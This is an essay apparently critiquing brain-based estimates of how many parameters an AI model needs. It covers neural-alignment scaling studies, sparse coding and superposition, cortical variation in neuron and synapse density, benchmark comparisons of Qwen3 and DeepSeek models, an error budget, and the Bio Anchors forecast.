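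The study scored each network by how well its activations linearly predicted recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2, 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. It also measured behavioural alignment, or how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. A score of 1 is the highest that noise in the data allows.

Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to each kind of score. Neural alignment follows 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16), where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 FLOPs. Behavioural alignment follows 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06). The next table gives the values of both curves at four scales.

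| Training computation, FLOPs | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10^23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Training CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, so the last row corresponds roughly to the network Zarncke paired with V1. That row is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warned that the curves might not hold beyond the scales they tested.

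Between 10^19 and 10^23 FLOPs, neural alignment rises by 0.05, while behavioural alignment rises by 0.26. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that most extra computation should go to more training images, and that network size should grow only as the 0.3 power of total computation. This 10,000-fold increase in computation would therefore make the network 16 times larger. Someone choosing P by neural alignment could see almost the same score for two networks that differ 16-fold in size.

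Alignment with V1 improved least with scale, and the gains increased through V2, V4 and IT. Convolutional networks had fairly high neural alignment before training, which fits Yerxa and colleagues' result with random weights. Size estimates most often start from V1, where alignment is least informative about size.

Changing the training method did not remove the plateau. Networks trained without labels also levelled off, and networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image moved along the same curve rather than above it. Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that scaling up current designs would not produce better models of the ventral stream. The score levels off at about half the maximum the data allow, so these networks probably lack something that more parameters can't supply.

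The behavioural curve is more relevant to the functional method, which requires only that the machine's output match the brain's. But it doesn't indicate a natural size either, because it keeps rising slowly. If extrapolated, it reaches 0.9 at about 10^32 FLOPs, 500 million times the computation used to train CoAtNet-7. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, and anyone estimating model size still has to decide what score is good enough.

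Some of the apparent gain from size in other studies may be an artefact of measurement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared representations as they grow and improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that greater width and depth raise raw similarity scores on their own. Correcting for chance largely removed the convergence in overall geometry (the distances between all the items), but networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

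Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, found the same problem with brain recordings. They took 14 networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up from the scalp, fed them recordings of six people watching a television series, and compared them with vision models that processed the same footage. In one family of EEG networks, the larger ones were more similar to DINOv2, an image model. But when the researchers shifted one signal in time so that the two no longer matched, similarity still increased with size at about the same rate. The larger networks were more sensitive to the resemblance between each moment and the one before it. Nearly all the similarities were still higher than chance, but the excess did not grow consistently with size.

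That study had few people and few networks, and it compared networks trained on brain activity, not the brain activity itself. Gokce and Schrimpf tested their predictions on new pictures, which reduces this inflation. Any inflation that remained would make their plateau more convincing, because the scores rose little even with it.

Alignment also changes when size stays fixed. Thorat and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict what the eyes would land on next, and compared it with networks of the same design trained to name the objects in a scene or match its caption. Of these, the network trained to predict the next glimpse most closely matched the later part of the ventral stream in human brain scans. It also beat a large set of leading vision models. The best of those was EfficientNet-B3, a classifier with about 12 million parameters that is one size up from the one Carlsmith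 used. Huang and colleagues found that networks with spiking units scored 6.6% higher on average than ordinary networks of the same depth and nearly the same design. Training and the type of unit can therefore each matter more than another hundred million parameters.

### Comparing networks with other brains

A score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two brains are to each other. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) measured this with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They scanned ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos, and measured how well activity in a region of one person's brain predicted activity in the same region of another's. They then compared 47 networks with that reference.

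On linear prediction, the best networks equalled or beat another person's brain in almost every visual region, but they did not on representational similarity analysis (RSA). A network can outdo a brain because brain scans contain noise that network activations lack. Averaging the scans of the other nine people gives a substantially higher reference score, which Höfling and colleagues suggest may be a more meaningful target.

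The highest-scoring networks had little in common. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting missing parts of videos, CLIP by matching pictures with captions, and VGGT by working out the three-dimensional layout of scenes. CLIP was among the best in both a convolutional and a transformer version. For most regions, several networks scored so close to the top that the differences between them meant little. If such different systems all predict V1 as well as another person's V1 does, the score can't show which of them computes what V1 computes.

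Höfling and colleagues then measured how well one person's V1 matched each visual region in another person. The pattern of these scores is V1's profile, and they built a profile for every other region in the same way. The profiles were very similar between people but differed between regions. A network that really resembles V1 should have V1's profile, matching V1 well and later areas less well.

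No network matched people's profiles as closely as those profiles matched each other. The V-JEPA networks, which led the ordinary ranking, had low profile scores for most regions, and on linear prediction they matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. They predict brain activity well, but that does not make them models of V1. There is also no reason to divide the size of such a network by V1's neuron count alone, since the network matches several other areas about as well.

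Each point in a functional MRI scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two systems can look alike in a scan but differ cell by cell. EEG has much finer timing but records an even larger mixture of cells. Baghel and colleagues used EEG to compare six convolutional networks and two transformers. Ten people had viewed 16,540 pictures, used to fit the EEG predictions, and 200 more, used to test them. The next table gives the peak correlation between predicted and measured EEG for five of the cases, with each network's approximate size.

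| Network | Parameters | Peak correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 0.670 |
| AlexNet | 61M | 0.677 |
| VGG-16 | 138M | 0.667 |
| DINOv2 transformer, all tokens | 86M | 0.656 |
| DINOv2 transformer, summary token only | 86M | 0.477 |

The three convolutional networks differ fivefold in size, but their scores differ by only 0.01, far less than the uncertainty of about 0.05 in each score. The last two rows are the same network with the same parameters. The transformer has patch tokens and one token that summarises the whole image. Using only the summary token lowered the score by 0.18, and using only the average of the patch tokens lowered it by 0.15. The choice of which of a network's numbers to compare with the brain affected the score much more than a fivefold difference in size.

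The two designs differed more in their deep layers. The convolutional networks matched EEG best in their early layers and less well in deeper ones. The transformers' deeper layers still matched relatively well, particularly more than 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Baghel and colleagues suggested that training a network to classify pictures makes it discard other information that the brain keeps. But two of their convolutional networks that had not learned to classify showed the same decline, so the design of the network is probably at least as important. CORnet-S, whose designers named its layers after V1, V2, V4 and IT, also matched EEG less well in its IT layer than in its earlier ones.

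### V1 activity fed into a late layer

Most comparisons pair V1 with a network's early layers. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, reached a different result by replacing a layer's activity with activity from a brain area and testing whether the network still gave the right answer. They argued that two signals can correlate without playing the same part in a computation, but that a network should pass this test if the layer corresponds to the brain area.

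Sexton and Love used one set of pictures to fit a linear translation from brain activity to the activity of a chosen layer of VGG-16. They then translated the brain activity of a subject viewing a new picture, put it into that layer and let the remaining layers name the object. In two sets of human brain scans, this worked best with a late layer for every brain area, including V1. Recordings of spikes from macaques gave the same result for V4 and IT. When Sexton and Love analysed the macaque data by the usual method, they found the familiar order, with early areas matching early layers.

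They attributed the difference to feedback. Most activity in an early area may reflect simple features such as edges, while a small part carries information about the object that has come back from later areas. The timing of the macaque recordings supported this. Overall firing in V4 predicted firing in IT before the reverse was true, but for information about the object's category, IT activity predicted V4 activity first.

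One objection is that brain scans can't supply the fine detail an early layer contains, whereas a late layer needs only a rough idea of the object. Sexton and Love replied that a claim of correspondence needs data good enough to support it, and that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise in its later layers rather than amplify it. The reply is fair, but better recordings might still drive the early layers well. Their results show that V1's activity contains information about the object, but they don't show that V1 computes that information.

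The choice of layer greatly affects the size estimate. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, of which 14.7 million are in its convolutional layers and only 38,720 are in the first two layers. Matching V1 to the first two layers instead of all the convolutional layers lowers the number of parameters per neuron by a factor of 380. The usual match between V1 and early layers does not justify the published estimates, which divide the whole network's parameters by the number of neurons in V1. Sexton and Love's result would justify them better, but only if V1 did the work of the layers before the one it drives.

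### Sparse codes and shared units

A network and V1 may use different numbers of units to represent the same features. V1 has about 280 million neurons and receives signals that come from about two million optic nerve fibres, or about 140 neurons per fibre. Neuroscientists call a code with more units than inputs overcomplete. Only a small share of V1's neurons are active at any moment, so the code is also sparse.

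Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 why such a code might suit vision. They trained a model to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned features, I ≈ a1φ1 + a2φ2 + …, where I is the patch, each φ is a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grew with the features' activity, which led the model to describe each patch with only a few features. The learned features were small edge detectors at different angles and scales, much like those of V1 neurons, though the model was trained without brain recordings.

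More features make the code sparser. If a model has detectors only for horizontal and vertical edges, a diagonal edge activates both. If it has a detector for each of many angles, the same edge strongly activates only one or two. The brain needs more neurons to do this, but it uses fewer spikes.

Artificial networks often do the opposite and use one unit for several features. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, researchers found a unit that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Two units can represent five features if each feature is a direction in the plane, 72 degrees from its neighbours. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the units' activity points in that feature's direction. When one feature is fully active, its reading is 1 and each neighbour's is cos 72°, or 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the right one. But when the features on either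 side of a third are both active, the third's reading is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the next layer wrongly detects it. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are active at once.

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that small networks learn arrangements like this when the features they need are rarely active, and called this superposition. A year later, Anthropic researchers separated the activity of a 512-unit layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Like the Olshausen and Field method it derives from, their method rebuilds the layer's activity from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. A layer that seems densely active can therefore hold a sparse, overcomplete code in fewer units than the code has features.

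A single V1 neuron can respond to several properties of an edge at once. Neurons are also noisy, so the brain may need several for each feature. Both effects make it hard to say how many features V1's 280 million neurons represent.

Counting units therefore makes a network look smaller than counting its features would. If each unit carries eight features, as in Anthropic's language model, a layer of 512 units that feeds another of the same size needs 262,144 weights. With a separate unit for every feature, each layer would have 4,096 units, and connecting them would take 16.8 million weights, or 64 times as many. This is an upper limit because many of the features would not need to connect. The factor of eight also comes from a language model and may not hold for a network like SAM2.

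V1 in both hemispheres has about 1,250 to 12,500 synapses for each parameter in SAM2. A factor of 64 would reduce that to between 20 and 200, and weight sharing could reduce it further. The gap could exist because V1 spreads features over many neurons, while an artificial network packs them into fewer units. Millidge instead took the large gap between the visual cortex and vision models as a sign that the brain uses its parameters inefficiently.

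## Extrapolating from sensory cortex to the rest of the brain

The last step of the calculation applies the ratio from a sensory area to a part of the brain that nobody has matched with a network. In *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs*, dnhkng estimated 1 to 8 billion parameters for the prefrontal cortex this way, and Zarncke did the same for the whole brain. The main argument for this step is that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere.

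### The case for a uniform cortex

Vernon Mountcastle made the classic version of this argument in 1978. In the 1950s he had found that vertically stacked neurons in the touch area of the cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus, and he called each stack a column. He later proposed that columns process their inputs in the same way all over the cortex, and that areas differ because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places. *The life of the cortical column* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". He relied on a count by Rockel and colleagues, who had found about 110 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide in nearly every area they sampled. Studies of development also supported his case, because young neurons climb into place along the fibres of supporting cells and so end up in vertical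 bands.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, defends a modern version in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that every column learns by the same method. Some of the best experimental support comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally supplies the auditory cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex became selective for the angle of edges, as V1 neurons are, and the ferrets could respond to light through the rewired pathway. But the map of preferred angles was less orderly than in a normal V1, so the auditory cortex had not fully become visual cortex.

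Even if every cortical area had the same structure and learned in the same way, the number of model parameters needed per neuron could differ between areas. Two networks with the same design and number of weights can learn different things, and one that has learned something repetitive can be shrunk much further without performing worse. V1 has many near-copies of the same edge detectors. If prefrontal neurons repeat one another less, a model would need more parameters per neuron to match them.

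### Differences in density and spines

The counts behind the uniformity claim have not held up well. Even the early studies found an exception in V1, which has about 270 neurons per cylinder in primates, compared with 80 to 120 in other areas, according to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*. An estimate that starts from V1 therefore starts from an atypical area. Rockel and colleagues also sampled only six sites. Collins and colleagues later measured 141 sites in baboon cortex, and *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* argues that the cortex's cellular structure changes in an orderly gradient from one end to the other.

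In the human hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues dissolved, V1 had 3.3 times as many neurons per milligram as the prefrontal region, which had about 17,700. The temporal lobe had about 18,000 per milligram, and all the regions in front of the occipital lobe followed the same relationship between volume and number of neurons. This suggests that the temporal lobe, which contains A1, is a better starting point than V1 for estimating the prefrontal cortex. But the count does not separate A1 from its neighbours, and it comes from one woman's brain.

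*Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) considers whether neuroscientists should retire the idea of the cortical column, since stained tissue shows no boundaries between columns. Mountcastle knew of this problem and proposed a narrower unit, the minicolumn, whose neurons he thought were connected mostly to one another. But in the paper's example from cat V1, 90% of the synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn.

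The largest known differences between areas are in the number of synapses per neuron. Guy Elston and his colleagues estimated this number by counting dendritic spines, each of which receives at least one excitatory synapse. They injected dye into single pyramidal cells in slices cut parallel to the surface of the cortex, so that all the branches around the base of a cell stayed within one slice. They counted the spines in each 10-micrometre segment of a branch, multiplied by the number of branches at that distance from the cell body, and added up the results. *Parallel Development of Chromatin Patterns, Neuron Morphology, and Connections* reports that this work covered about 2,000 cells in layer III, one of the upper layers, from 27 areas in more than 15 macaques.

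Elston and Fujita (2014) report in *Pyramidal cell development* that an adult layer III cell in macaque V1 has 600 to 900 spines. A cell in prefrontal area 12 grows 15,900 spines and then loses 7,400, leaving about 8,500, or 9 to 14 times as many as in V1. *Pyramidal cell development* puts the difference between V1 and prefrontal cortex in adult primates at 23-fold, compared with twofold across the whole mouse cortex. Evidence that the mouse cortex is fairly uniform is therefore a poor guide to the human cortex.

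The difference is smaller in layer V, deeper in the cortex. Oga, Elston and Fujita (2017), in *Postnatal Dendritic Growth and Spinogenesis of Layer-V Pyramidal Cells*, counted about 1,000 spines per adult cell in V1 and 3,287 in area 12, a ratio of 3.3. Cells in TE, which is part of IT, had 3,076, so by this measure IT is much closer to prefrontal cortex than V1 is. The adult figures come from only two monkeys, whose V1 cells differed twofold in total branch length.

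V1 and IT may not learn in the same way. In one experiment that Elston and Fujita describe, repeated electrical stimulation of connections in the upper layers weakened responses in V1 and strengthened them in TE, which is part of IT, and both changes lasted.

### The prefrontal estimate with synapses included

The next table multiplies the prefrontal estimates from SAM2 and CoAtNet-7 by the ratio of synapses per neuron in prefrontal cortex to synapses per neuron in V1. The calculation uses 280 million neurons for V1 and 1.3 billion for prefrontal cortex.

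| Evidence for the difference | Synapses per neuron, prefrontal ÷ V1 | Estimate from SAM2 | Estimate from CoAtNet-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 1 | 1.0B | 11.6B |
| Layer V spines, macaque | 3.3 | 3.4B | 38B |
| Layer III spines, macaque | 9–14 | 10–15B | 110–165B |
| Layer III spines, adult primates | 23 | 24B | 270B |

The SAM2 estimate in the third row includes the 12 to 14 billion that dnhkng was trying to explain. This match is not impressive, because the CoAtNet-7 estimate comes almost as close without any correction.

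A factor near 3 is more believable for the prefrontal cortex as a whole than one near 23. The layer III counts cover only the branches around the base of one type of cell. Prefrontal tissue also has less than a third as many neurons per milligram as V1, so if each neuron had 23 times as many synapses, a milligram of prefrontal cortex would contain seven times as many synapses as a milligram of V1. Electron-microscope counts suggest a far smaller difference. If synapses are equally dense everywhere, the neuron densities that Ribeiro and colleagues measured imply a factor of 3.3, the same as the factor from the layer V spine counts.

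Those densities also imply that V1 has 640 million neurons, which lowers the estimate and offsets most of the synapse correction. SAM2 then has 0.35 parameters per V1 neuron, and the prefrontal estimate is 0.46 billion parameters before counting synapses. Multiplying by 3.3 to account for synapses gives 1.5 billion. This is closer to the original 1.0 billion than the 3.4 billion that results from correcting only for synapses.

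Elston's group found that A1 cells, like V1 cells, lose more spines than they gain after birth. dnhkng's estimate of 7.8 billion parameters, based on A1 and Parakeet, therefore probably needs some upward correction. The estimate based on Broca's area and Kokoro probably needs less correction, because Broca's area is in the frontal lobe.

Counting synapses instead of neurons lowers the whole-brain estimate considerably. Nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are granule cells, which receive only four or five synapses each, or roughly 0.3 trillion in total. Its 15 million Purkinje cells, the main output neurons, have 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each and add 0.15 to 1.5 trillion. The cerebellum has about 250 times as many neurons as V1 but a similar number of synapses. Most of Zarncke's whole-brain figure therefore comes from cells with very few connections.

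### Facts and skills in the same weights

Language models use parameters to store facts that speech recognisers barely need. Parakeet has to encode how words sound and which words tend to follow one another. A model that answers exam questions also needs facts such as what a drug does or who signed a treaty, and it stores them in the same weights it uses to reason. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much language models could store by training them on made-up facts, such as invented biographies, and found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate a 14-billion-parameter model could store at most 3.5 gigabytes of facts, even if it used all its capacity for them.

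The brain does not keep most of its facts in the prefrontal cortex. People who lose tissue at the front of the temporal lobes gradually forget what words and objects mean, often while their reasoning stays fairly intact. Comparing a whole language model with the prefrontal cortex therefore includes the parameters that store the model's facts but omits most of the brain tissue that stores facts. dnhkng partly allowed for this by proposing that a 14-billion-parameter model should look up facts in files on disk (retrieval-augmented generation). The parameters that such a model still uses to store facts make it larger than reasoning alone would require. Researchers can't count these parameters directly in a trained model, because the same weights are used for both facts and reasoning.

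Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that dnhkng cites, shows that a model can have strong skills but know few facts. In Microsoft's technical report, it scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard graduate-level science questions with four options each, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51%. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was unsure of, which lowers its score somewhat, but Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 21%. The choice of P therefore depends on the test, since 14 billion parameters seem like plenty for the science questions but even 70 billion seem too few for factual recall.

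### Small and large models on the same tests

If 1 to 8 billion parameters were the natural size for reasoning, scores on reasoning tests should level off in that range. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, are useful for checking this because the company trained many sizes in similar ways. The next table compares them on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. It also includes DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model from the same year, and a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that DeepSeek trained further on R1's written reasoning.

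| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 48% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 74% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek's version | 8B | 86% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 79% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B (22B used per token) | 86% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671B (37B used per token) | 91% | 81% |

The scores rise steeply up to 4 billion parameters and more slowly after that, with no plateau at 8 billion or 14 billion. DeepSeek's extra training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by ten points, matching a model 30 times its size, but did not raise its science score. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of extra parameters is added knowledge, though GPQA questions also need reasoning.

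The table neither confirms nor refutes the prefrontal estimate, because almost any row could count as "as good as a person". The smallest model beats most people at competition mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter models score close to the 65% that specialists averaged on the larger question set from which GPQA Diamond is drawn. Neither test measures planning over days or weeks, which also depends on the prefrontal cortex. The models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which partly makes up for their small size because they use their weights more times. All of these models date from 2025, and any threshold taken from the table would soon be out of date, as DeepSeek's ten points show.

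The comparison is hard to extend to the strongest models because their developers seldom publish sizes. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in 2023, citing competition and safety, and Anthropic and Google generally don't give parameter counts for their flagship models. The upper end of the table therefore has to come from developers who release their models' weights.

### An error budget

Each term in the estimate has a range, and the ranges can be combined to see how far the prefrontal figure could move. The prefrontal neuron count needs a range too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the frontal lobe has 34% of the cortex's neurons and that 85% of those are prefrontal, if premotor areas count as prefrontal. That is 29% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or 4.6 billion instead of 1.3 billion.

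Errors in a product multiply, so their logarithms are easier to work with. A range whose ends differ by a factor of 100 covers two powers of ten, or one on either side of the middle. The last column of the next table gives this half-width for each term.

| Term | Range | Factor | Half-width, powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in V1 | 280M to 1.1B | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| Areas that do the visual task | V1 alone to the whole ventral stream | 2.5 | 0.20 |
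| Neurons in the prefrontal cortex | 1.3B to 4.6B | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| Choice of network | smallest SAM 2 to CoAtNet-7 | 64 | 0.90 |
| Synapses per neuron | equal to 23 times as many | 23 | 0.68 |
| Recurrence | none to a third fewer parameters | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Weight sharing | no correction to 500 copies | 500 | 1.35 |

Independent errors are seldom all in the same direction, so the usual rule is to square the half-widths, add them and take the square root. Without weight sharing, this gives 1.22 powers of ten, so the estimate could be about 17 times too high or too low. The middle of the six ranges is 3.4 billion parameters, and the combined range is 0.2 to 57 billion. That range includes both the 1 to 8 billion that dnhkng calculated and the 12 to 14 billion of the models that calculation was meant to explain, so the rough agreement between those figures is very weak evidence for the method.

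Accounting for weight sharing raises the middle estimate to 76 billion parameters and widens the range to about 1 billion to 5 trillion. But the factor of 500 for weight sharing is an upper limit. It applies only if a network that did the prefrontal cortex's job could not reuse its weights at all, and a language model reuses its weights for every token. The narrower range is probably closer to the truth, but its upper end of 57 billion should be higher by some unknown amount.

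Some of the terms depend on each other. The definition of the prefrontal cortex is unrelated to the choice of network, but the amount of weight sharing depends on that choice. The number of neurons in V1 and the number of synapses per neuron are also linked, because denser tissue leaves less room for synapses around each cell, so their errors partly cancel. Leaving out both terms would narrow the uncertainty only from 17-fold to 9-fold in either direction, because the choice of network alone contributes 8-fold.

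Counting V1's neurons perfectly would narrow the 17-fold uncertainty only to 15-fold. Agreeing on what a network must do to count as a match for V1 would narrow it far more, but that is a decision about the task, which anatomical measurements can't settle.

### Sufficiency and prediction

Some of the confusion about these estimates comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that a network of a given size is enough for a task, which anyone can check by running the network. Parakeet gets fewer than 2% of words wrong on clear speech with 600 million parameters, so 600 million are enough for that task, however many neurons A1 has. This is only an upper limit on the size required, because a smaller network might do as well with better training. Failure at a given size is less informative, because poor training could be the cause.

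The other claim is that a brain ratio predicts how large a network must be for an ability that no network has yet shown. This requires the ratio to be the same across brain areas, which dnkhng's three pairs can test. Parakeet and A1 give 6 parameters per neuron. That ratio predicts 840 million parameters for V1, about 4 times the 224 million in SAM2, and 600 million for Broca's area, about 7 times the 82 million in Kokoro. Millidge's original ratio for language is much further off, predicting a network for the visual cortex thousands of times larger than Stable Diffusion.

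These misses occur between abilities that networks already have, and speech, hearing and vision are probably more like one another than like planning. dnhkng also compared the prefrontal estimate with models that already existed. A real test would require writing down the ratio, the target area and the ability in advance, then seeing at what size networks acquire the ability.

### Cotra's forecast

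Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, made a prediction in advance, though it used training computation instead of parameters. She made several guesses at the computation needed to train an AI as capable as a person, most of them based on the brain, and weighted them. She then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to project when developers could afford that much computation. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

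In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander wrote that this date "no longer seems plausible". He credited Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come mainly from more computation, and attributed most of the error to her assumption about algorithms. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on one study of image classifiers, and had said she had looked into this part of the model least. Later data showed a gain of about 200% a year. Effective computation (the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the forecast 3.6-fold. A later version of the model, rerun with the measured rates, gives a date of 2030.

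Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the whole method was flawed, partly because he distrusted the anchors and partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thought that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date.

The brain comparison had little effect on Cotra's forecast. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the brain anchor moves the date by about one year, and a thousandfold error moves it by about three. Cotra's date was wrong for reasons that had almost nothing to do with the brain.
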